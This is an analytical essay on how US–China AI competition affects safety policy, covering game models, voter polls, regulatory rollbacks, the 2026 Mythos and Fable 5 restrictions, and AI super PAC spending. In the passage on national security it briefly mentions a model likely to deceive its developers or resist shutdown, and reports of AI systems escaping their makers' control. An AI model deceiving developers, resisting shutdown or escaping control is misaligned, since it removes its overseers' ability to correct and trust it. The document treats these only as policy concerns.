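Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were surprised to find that risk increases when teams know each other's skill. The leader can then work out exactly how much safety it can keep and still win. That amount is its lead divided by enmity, which is almost nothing in a close race. With two teams, full enmity and μ still at 1, the average risk rises from 50% to about 67%. With half the enmity, it rises from zero to about 42%.

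The same formula supports part of the case for racing, since a team with a large enough lead chooses full safety. But that lead has to come from skill, for example from better researchers or chips, which would let a country be more careful. If a country gets ahead by dropping safety rules, it has already given up the safety that its lead would have allowed.

The model covers only information about who is ahead. It leaves out what inspectors could report about whether each side is keeping its safety promises, which could help both countries reach the careful outcome in the stag hunt. The model also assumes that the first system ends the race, which is less plausible if rivals can copy new abilities within months.

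### How much speed safety costs

The two-country game favored racing by assuming that a country that raced always beat a careful one. Under that assumption, and with a 20% risk of disaster, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. Suppose instead that the racer wins only 60% of the time, because being careful slows a country only a little. With the same 20% risk, a country facing a careful rival now gets 6 points by being careful and 5.6 by racing. If the rival races, it gets about 5 points by being careful and 4.8 by racing. Caution is now the better choice in both cases.

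Abiri argues that the cost of safety rules is small. Companies report that well-designed governance frameworks streamline their work, and clear rules reduce uncertainty about liability. Abiri also cites research on environmental regulation, including a review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato that found its effects on competitiveness were generally small.

A defender of the AI race can reply that car makers and power companies compete over decades, while a few months may decide who leads in AI. If the American lead were only three months, a 30-day review of each new model could use up a third of it.

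The race argument is stronger against some safety rules than others. A pre-release review delays a model's release, but the company can keep training its next model in the meantime. Incident reports and outside audits take staff time but cause little delay. But a long pause in training could erase a country's entire lead unless its rivals paused too.

Because leads don't last, as Abiri points out, even a short delay could make a country lose first place. But first place is also worth less if the runner-up catches up within months, and in the game, a smaller loss from coming second makes caution more attractive.

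### What voters choose

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of respondents wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Gallup conducted the survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that promotes American competitiveness in technology and had no obvious reason to hope for that result.

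Fox News (2026) got almost the same result in May when it asked voters about public interests and innovation. The parties barely differed, with 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans putting the public first (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). That question did not mention China, but an earlier Fox poll did, and about eight in ten voters still preferred careful development (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*).

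The closest result came from Trump's supporters, in a May 2026 poll described in Politico's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump’s AI agenda*. Among Trump voters who don't identify with his MAGA movement, 54% put safety first even if that meant China developed AI faster. MAGA voters split 42% to 42%.

The table gives the choices as the pollsters or journalists described them.

| Poll | Choice for safety | Choice for speed | Safety | Speed |
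|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with SCSP (Vigers and Lall) | Maintain rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer such rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 (Balara) | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
| Fox News, May 2026 | Protect public interests, even if it slows innovation | Promote innovation, even if it increases risks to the public | 80% | 19% |
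| Politico, non-MAGA Trump voters | Make sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 54% | Not reported |
| Politico, MAGA Trump voters | Same | Same | 42% | 42% |

Republicans appear much more eager for speed in Politico's poll than in the Fox poll of the same month. One reason may be that Politico's question specified what they would lose by slowing down. China moving ahead is a more specific loss than slower innovation, and China is a rival that many Republicans distrust.

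Even so, polls that mention China don't usually find a majority for faster AI development. In an April 2026 Change Research poll of 2,702 registered voters, a majority wanted stricter rules even if they might give China the lead, Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*. Republicans were less enthusiastic than Democrats, but more of them supported such rules than opposed them. Opinion was similar in June 2024, when 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans in an AIPI poll preferred careful control to being the first country with extremely powerful AI, Time reported.

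Most of these voters also care about the race. In Gallup's survey, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, nearly the same share that put safety rules first. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public appears to regard winning as a top national priority. Support seems milder in Pew's figures from June 2026. About three-quarters thought American leadership was at least somewhat important, but only 43% called it extremely or very important (54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats).

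Many Americans also mistakenly think their country is behind. Pew found that 36% believed China had more advanced AI, while 12% believed the United States did. If fear of falling behind made people willing to give up safety rules, the polls should show more support for speed than they do.

The age group that cares most about American leadership in AI also seems to be the most cautious, which is another hint that people don't see the two goals as opposites. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over thought American leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. In the Fox poll, older voters were also the most likely to put the public's protection ahead of innovation, with 88% doing so compared with 66% of younger voters.

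All of these questions make caution easy to choose. Gallup asked about "maintaining" rules, as if they already existed, and included data security, which almost everyone wants. Fox News described the alternative as increasing risks to the public, which no politician would campaign on. A supporter of racing would say that speed reduces the danger by keeping China from winning. The polls show what people value when they accept that safety rules work and slow development somewhat. They are weaker evidence of what people would choose after months of advertisements claiming that the rules would make the country less safe.

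Some pollsters have tilted the question further. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters to choose between two quotations from Trump officials. Seventy-one percent preferred Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise to "make sure that things stay safe", and 12% preferred David Sacks's line that "we've got to let the private sector cook". ARI is an advocacy group that wants AI safeguards, and it chose a particularly unreassuring quotation for the other side.

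Most Republicans in the Fox poll wanted the United States to regulate AI independently, yet 77% of Republicans in ARI's poll supported Trump negotiating an AI agreement with China. ARI had described the deal as one in which Trump would "force them to agree to American rules". Some Republicans will evidently accept cooperation if it is presented as a win for the United States. Similarly, support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% in a survey by the nonprofit Fathom when it would require the United States to give up some control, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

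### A seven-country experiment

When a poll question sets safety against speed, people can learn from it what the debate is about. Lundgren and Tallberg used a less direct method in December 2025, when they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

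People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its goal was safety rather than innovation. The other two features mattered only about a quarter as much. In many of the pairs, both proposals had the same goal, which makes the gap look smaller. Where the goals differed, the split works out to roughly 60% for safety and 40% for innovation, which is a clear preference but well below the 80% in the polls.

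The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States and weaker in India. In China it pointed the same way but was not statistically significant. Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and the Chinese preferred national ones. Whether people leaned left or right made no difference to which proposals they chose. People who considered AI dangerous or unpredictable favored safety more strongly, while people with high incomes, university-level education and managerial or professional jobs favored it less. Policymakers mostly belong to the latter group, which may help explain why they find the race argument more persuasive than voters do.

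The experiment named no rival country, so it tested safety against innovation in general. It also attached no downside to either, so someone who chose safety didn't have to accept a slower economy or a Chinese lead.

### Whether the argument changes minds

Few randomized studies have tested the race argument on voters, and none seems to have measured its effect on support for safety rules. The closest evidence is a survey by America's New Majority Project, which asked people about AI policy before and after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. The share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, but 50% still wanted limits.

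That is a large shift for a short prompt. The procedure may have caused some of it, since people who hear an argument and then get the same question again can guess what the pollster expects. The survey also had no group that answered twice without hearing about China. Even if the whole shift was real, it did not produce a majority for speed. Similarly, in a University of Maryland survey from August 2025, people were receptive to the argument that regulation could harm innovation, yet majorities of both parties went on to support all five proposals for regulating AI domestically (CISSM, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

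It is also less clear than the headlines suggest how often politicians make the argument. Schiff used automated text analysis to look for three frames in messages about AI from 2017 to 2019: ethics (bias, rights and safety), innovation (growth and productivity), and competition (the threat of losing to China). A message could contain more than one frame.

| Messages about AI | Total | Ethics | Innovation | Competition |
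|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets by members of Congress | 1,477 | 28% | 28% | 13% |
| Tweets by the public | 4.9 million | 5% | 19% | 4% |
| New York Times articles | 5,773 | 68% | 90% | 69% |

Newspaper articles are much longer than tweets, so they have more room for every frame. In their tweets, members of Congress mentioned competition about three times as often as the public did. But they mentioned ethics more than twice as often as competition, so the race was not their main theme before ChatGPT.

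No similar count seems to exist for the years since. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) covers six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry, and Leach found that they used stories about AI's future to portray other ways of governing it as "everything from infeasible to anti-American". Leach interpreted the testimony but didn't count frames, so the study can't show whether talk of a race became more common.

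*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) reports the best experiment on politicians themselves, which also predates ChatGPT. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff sent each of about 7,300 state legislators one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, and others gave expert information. Some dealt with economic and geopolitical competition, such as the rivalry between the United States and China, and others with social and ethical problems, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group got only basic facts about the organization that sent the email. They then recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar about AI.

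Legislators who received a story were 30% more likely to respond than those in the control group, and expert information was equally effective. Legislators of both parties were as interested in ethical harm as in competition with China.

This is good evidence that the race argument did not especially interest state legislators in 2021. It is weaker evidence of how they would vote, because a click shows interest in a subject, not support for a policy. A legislator might read about China and decide that the state needs more computer science teachers. Republican legislators also had not yet heard a president of their own party argue, as Trump since has, that regulation would give China the lead.

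## What governments changed when they put competitiveness first

Voters mostly refuse to trade safety for speed in polls, but governments can make that trade without asking them. Since the start of 2025, the United States, the European Union and Britain have repealed, postponed or renamed parts of their AI safety policy while talking about growth and foreign rivals. It is harder to show that the competitiveness frame caused these losses than to show that they happened.

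A convincing case would need a specific safety measure that a government dropped, delayed or weakened, officials who gave competitiveness as their reason at the time, and no better explanation, such as lobbying, cost or a change of government. Lobbying is hard to separate from competitiveness because companies that oppose a rule usually argue that it helps their foreign rivals. The case then depends on whether officials would have done what the company wanted without that argument. These criteria miss any measure that officials never proposed because they expected the argument to defeat it.

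### The United States in 2025

Trump repealed Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, which ended the government's legal basis for requiring developers to share their safety test results. Three days later, he signed a replacement that aimed "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR). *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the new order, says Biden's requirements would stifle innovation and "threaten American technological leadership".

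Trump dropped a safety measure and gave competitiveness as the reason, but the change of government explains the repeal at least as well. Officials also said it kept a campaign promise. The 2024 Republican platform had made that promise while complaining of left-wing ideas, and its passage on AI didn't mention China. The practical loss was also fairly small, because the Commerce Department never finished the rule for regular reports that it had proposed in September 2024.

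Vance's speech in Paris three weeks later changed no rules. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he suspected that big companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. He also said that not all safety concerns would disappear. American officials and foreign governments could learn from the speech which issues the administration wanted to hear about, but it isn't evidence that any particular safety measure was lost.

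The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contained more than 90 federal actions. When he presented it, Trump promised to "do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence", CIO Dive reported. Yet the plan included a good deal of safety work:

- research on how AI models reach their answers and how people can keep control of them;
- government tests of frontier models for national security risks;
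- screening of orders for synthetic DNA, to keep dangerous sequences away from people who might make a pathogen;
- preparations for responding to AI incidents.

The plan did not replace the reporting requirements Biden had imposed, and most of its safety work depended on research funding or developers' voluntary cooperation. It also recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guide to managing AI risks. That recommendation had more to do with the administration's dislike of "woke" AI than with competitiveness.

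In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". Carvao (2025) saw the new name as a turn from long-term risk and public accountability toward innovation and speed. But MacKenzie welcomed it in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie was writing for ARI, which wants stricter AI safeguards and so had little reason to play down a loss.

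The center's list of tasks supports MacKenzie on testing. Lutnick told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to evaluate models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It was also to look for hidden malicious behavior, but the list mentioned this only for adversaries' systems. The rest of the list fits Carvao's reading better. The center, previously a safety institute, was to assess the state of international AI competition and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which made it partly an advocate for the industry it tested.

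CAISI continued to test AI models. In May 2026, it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. The center can evaluate models before and after release, and developers may supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed (Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*, 2026). In October, Scale AI published a benchmark for judging how risky a model is in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the center (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026).

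But the center had a small budget and unstable leadership. It received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its director lost the job in April 2026 within days of being hired, and the next resigned after a few months. By August the center had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the White House would alter or mute the findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the center more money and influence.

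Any of this could have weakened the center's work more than the new name did. But officials gave no public reason for withholding the reports, so it is unclear whether competitiveness was the motive. A new name alone is poor evidence of what an agency does. The center has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The change came after Trump told agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because he thinks the technology is "not artificial, it's super" (Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

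### Delays in Europe and a new name in Britain

The European Union delayed more rules than the United States repealed, though its leadership changed less. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the European Commission a report on why Europe's economy was falling behind. He argued that the EU's many technology laws were holding back young companies. A year later, he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems until people better understood their drawbacks.

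High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Most of the rules for them were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. But in November the Commission proposed a delay as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. The version that became law in 2026 postponed the rules for uses such as hiring by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2, 2028.

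The Omnibus is a fairly strong case of crowding out. The Commission presented it as a way to make Europe more competitive. Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the AI Act and when it proposed the delay, so a change of government does not obviously explain the delay, although the Parliament had moved to the right in 2024.

The delay also had a practical reason, which was that European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards companies would use to show that they complied. This made some delay reasonable, but it didn't make this one unavoidable, because the AI Act allows the Commission to adopt its own specifications when standards are missing. The companies also lobbied for the delay on competitiveness grounds, and that probably mattered too.

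But most of what the EU postponed was not AI safety policy in the sense of preventing severe harm. The AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, as planned, and the Omnibus did not postpone them. In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that explains how developers can meet those duties, for example by writing a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

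The AI liability directive is a weaker example because it was already stuck, and competitiveness was one of several reasons to abandon it. The Commission proposed it in 2022 to make it easier for people to sue over harm caused by AI, and announced its withdrawal on February 11, 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris. The Commission's official reason was that it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. The EU had also just extended its general product liability law to software, which made the directive seem less necessary. The timing suggested American pressure, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that the Commission was giving in to Trump and said it wanted to help European companies.

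Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days later. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, linked the change to economic growth. The institute would focus on risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and leave aside bias and freedom of speech. It kept studying loss of control over AI systems, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on making them do what their developers intend. In 2026, it helped test the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before release, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

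Britain kept most of its work on severe harm after the name change. The delay to Labour's promised bill on frontier models is better evidence than the name change that international rivalry weakened British policy, because ministers first held the bill back to stay in line with the Trump administration.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments also dropped the word "safety" from the name of their main series of AI summits, which began in Britain in 2023.

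| Summit | Name | Main agreement | Who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | A declaration that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | A declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI, and a separate set of company safety commitments | Ten countries and the EU for the declaration; 16 companies for the commitments |
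| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the United States or Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | A voluntary declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with secure and trusted AI as one of seven themes | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China |

The most specific loss concerned shared thresholds for severe risk, meaning the points at which a model's abilities become too dangerous without extra protection. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on these thresholds and planned to discuss proposals in France. The Paris summit's statement contained no thresholds, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in AI and promise simpler rules.

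The competitiveness frame is not the only explanation for this change, because each host also chose its own subject. France wanted investors, and India wanted poorer countries to get more of the benefits of AI. Many governments that care little about winning a race have other reasons to talk about jobs, languages and access to computers. Only the United States and Britain stayed out of the Paris statement. Vance attacked excessive regulation at the summit, while the British government said it refused to sign partly because the statement did not deal well enough with national security, which is also a kind of safety.

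The summit declarations drew broader agreement as their commitments became weaker. The United States signed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi, where the head of its delegation also rejected global governance of AI. Some of the safety work begun at Bletchley Park has continued outside the declarations. An international panel of scientists still publishes a safety report, and its 2026 edition covered misuse, malfunctions including loss of control, and risks to society as a whole, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

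### The American reversal of 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos and gave access only to selected partners. The company said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. By early May, the White House, which had promised to free AI from government, was "preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful new models", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

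Kevin Hassett, a senior economic adviser to Trump, suggested licensing AI models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Technology companies and others in the White House objected. Trump's staff instead drafted an order under which developers could volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release.

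Trump was due to sign it on May 21. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, while some company executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his job as AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could turn into compulsory licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead.

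This is the clearest American case of competitiveness weakening a safety measure. Trump himself gave competitiveness as the reason, and no election came between the draft and the delay. Lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation, but the lobbyist largely made the race argument too. The industry also wasn't united against the order, since several of its leaders had agreed to attend the signing. One anonymous source suggested that Trump simply "hates regulation", which would make China an excuse. That is possible, but it doesn't fit well with his actions over the next month.

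He signed a revised order on June 2, twelve days after the canceled ceremony. The main change was that developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days instead of 90. According to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight*, Sacks called this "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying new models. In effect, the race argument limited the government's review to the time it could take without delaying a release.

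In the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump told the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they could carry out cyberattacks. Developers could then give the government early access and help choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get access before other users. The order ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". CSIS doubted that it would change much, because most major developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models.

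Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 was a version of the same model with stronger safeguards, which Anthropic had just released to the public. Anthropic decided it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the export controls the government's "most significant step to date" to restrict access to advanced AI.

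Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its security concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It had seen the technique find only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to every developer. The company had a commercial interest in making this argument, but the government published no evidence against it.

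The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to a company notice quoted by Willison (2026). By then, OpenAI had agreed at the government's request to limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress cited a July 8 Axios report that the administration had approved a broad release.

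These restrictions count as evidence against crowding out only if they pass the same sort of test as the losses did. Officials cited national security, but another motive is plausible because the Defense Department had named Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, after a dispute over how the military could use its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that nobody explained why the government had singled out Anthropic, which led some people to suspect that the company was a target. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says it was hard to tell whether the government had made a safety decision or "an attempt to crush a company it dislikes".

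The GPT-5.6 case makes it less likely that a grudge was the whole explanation. OpenAI had no comparable quarrel with the administration, but it also had to launch its new model more slowly than planned. Both restrictions imposed the kind of delay Trump had said he wanted to avoid. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The administration took that risk, so it did not always put the race first.

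Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system had become compulsory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, called it licensing in all but name. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion in June. Biden's order had never stopped a developer from releasing a model. The government repealed that order for being too burdensome, but within 18 months it was deciding when two of the leading companies could sell their products.

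Putting competitiveness first may still have done harm by leaving the government unprepared. Saif Khan, a former technology adviser to Biden, told Politico that because officials had dismissed the risks, they had done "no preparatory work" and hired none of the experts they needed, PYMNTS reported. His criticism may be partisan, but the state of CAISI gives it some support. A well-staffed center with published thresholds might have decided in advance how serious a jailbreak has to be before a model must be withdrawn from the market.

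### South Korea's combined law

South Korea combined the two aims without needing an emergency to do so. Its National Assembly passed a general AI law by 260 votes to 1 in December 2024, even though the parties were deeply hostile to each other. That same month, the president declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him. The law took effect in January 2026, while a new government was spending heavily to make the country one of the world's top three AI powers.

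Most of the law promotes the industry by supporting data centers, research and training. It also requires companies to label AI-generated content and manage the risks of "high-impact" systems in areas such as health care and hiring. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for handling incidents. Biden's order had used the same threshold for its reporting requirement.

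South Korea's law shows that a government campaigning for AI leadership can also pass binding safety rules. The rules are mild, though, partly because of concerns about competitiveness. The largest fine is 30 million won, around $20,000, and the science ministry promised not to fine companies for at least a year. South Korean developers' models have also been much too small to meet the computing threshold, so the strictest duties fall mainly on foreign companies. Legislators could therefore support those duties without slowing down the national champions they were trying to build.

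### What national security lets in

When the Trump administration did act on AI risks, it nearly always called them security risks. This gave officials legal powers they would not otherwise have had. Congress has passed no law that lets the government block an unsafe AI model. But the Commerce Department can notify a company by private letter that it needs an export license for activities that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. According to Just Security, this power was the most likely basis for the order to Anthropic. The department had regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but had never used them for anything so broad.

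Security language also seems to help Republicans support a testing body. In June 2026, the House Science Committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put CAISI into law and authorize funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would protect the center from being closed by executive order, which is how Trump ended Biden's reporting requirements.

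The drawback is that some dangers do not count as security risks. Under the June order, a model qualifies for early review only if it is skilled at cyberattacks. A model that was average at hacking but likely to deceive its developers or resist being shut down could therefore miss that review. In September 2026, after alarming reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, ABC News reported. His administration didn't say how it would check compliance. Officials had used export controls in response to a disputed jailbreak, but they asked only for promises about loss of control. Governments have given even less attention to bias and discrimination, which both the American and British institutes left out of their new descriptions.

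National security also brings secrecy. The administration finished its voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, it refused to release key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them (The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments. Voters may never learn about it if the NSA's test lets a dangerous model through.

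Secrecy makes it difficult for public attention to improve the rules, since Culpepper's argument depends on voters seeing when politicians side with business. It could also make AI safety more partisan. The Center for American Progress imagined a president giving the Republican National Committee early access to a new model while denying it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the Democrats would have no way to check under an unpublished framework. Even before these decisions, most Democrats did not trust the government to regulate AI.

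Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block a model, but in its statement on the June directive it said it wanted a law to set the terms of that power, with an open and fair procedure based on technical evidence. Frazier and Rozenshtein also thought that stable policy would have to come from Congress. The administration instead had a power it could use against one company on a Friday afternoon and give up 18 days later, without telling the public what the danger had been.

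## Campaign money from the AI industry and its critics

Lasting national rules for AI would have to come from Congress, and in 2026 AI investors, executives and companies spent heavily on congressional elections. AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The candidates they supported in close November races mostly lost, probably mainly because most were Republicans in a very good year for Democrats.

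### How the spending is meant to work

No super PAC can afford to choose all 435 members of the House. The largest AI network spent about $8 million against one candidate, and at that price $100 million would pay for about 12 such attacks. The plan is to reward or punish a few politicians as an example to the others. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, described both sides' message in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026): a politician who leads a push for AI regulation without the industry's input can expect attacks from one side and help from the other.

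A threat like this is cheap when it works, because the super PAC has to spend money only against politicians who ignore it. But it works only if politicians believe that the super PAC could target them next and that its spending could cost them their seats. An attack on a candidate who was going to lose anyway can still convince them, as long as the super PAC gets credit for the defeat.

The donors want friendly members of Congress, and their ads can win votes in a district without being about AI. Before a Texas primary in March 2026, a pro-AI super PAC spent about $372,000 on an ad that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior" and a "Trump conservative". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the ad never explicitly mentioned AI, and came closest when it praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China".

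The crypto industry had used the same method in 2024 through a super PAC, Fairshake. It spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a California Democrat who lost her Senate primary, and helped to unseat Sherrod Brown, the Democratic senator from Ohio and a critic of crypto, according to Fortune (2025). Fairshake announced that Brown was leaving the Senate "thanks to our efforts" (White, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026). Brown might well have lost anyway, since Trump won Ohio easily that year. But GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* credits Fairshake with helping to elect more than 50 candidates, and politicians had reason to fear it. Josh Vlasto, one of the two leaders of the largest pro-AI network, is also a spokesman for Fairshake.

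### The two networks

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025. Public First followed months later to counter its influence. Each has one arm that supports Democrats and another that supports Republicans.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under a single national standard that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no federal freeze on state laws without adequate national rules |
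| Main known donors | Marc Andreessen ($25 million), Ben Horowitz ($25 million), Greg and Anna Brockman ($25 million together) | Anthropic ($20 million to a linked nonprofit), its chief executive Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Arm for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy |
| Arm for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values |

The two networks disagree less than their fights suggest. Both support some safeguards and want to protect children online, according to a CNBC report that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Their main dispute is about preemption, particularly what Congress should require of AI companies before it stops states from making their own rules.

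Leading the Future and Public First also have commercial interests behind them. Molly White, who tracks the technology industry's political spending, said in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the antagonism between them "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic." OpenAI itself keeps its distance from Leading the Future, although the company's president is among the largest donors. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic openly supports Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to Public First, but stipulated that its money could not go to elections.

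Neither side is fully transparent. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, so Anthropic's gift is public only because Anthropic announced it. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules.

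Leading the Future said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026), but three months later the research group OpenSecrets tallied just over $75 million in federal filings. Part of the difference is money that was promised but never given. The network had said the Brockmans would give $50 million, but in June Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that the couple had no plans to give more than the $25 million they had already contributed. He felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction at work, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

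By late June, super PACs that favored AI safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million for groups that wanted lighter regulation, Rogelberg reported. Some of the safety money came from people connected to Leading the Future. In July, some OpenAI employees pledged a combined total of over $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC that campaigns for stricter rules, according to Stan.

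### The New York primary

The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. In October 2025, he entered the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan. The district is so Democratic that the primary in effect chooses its representative.

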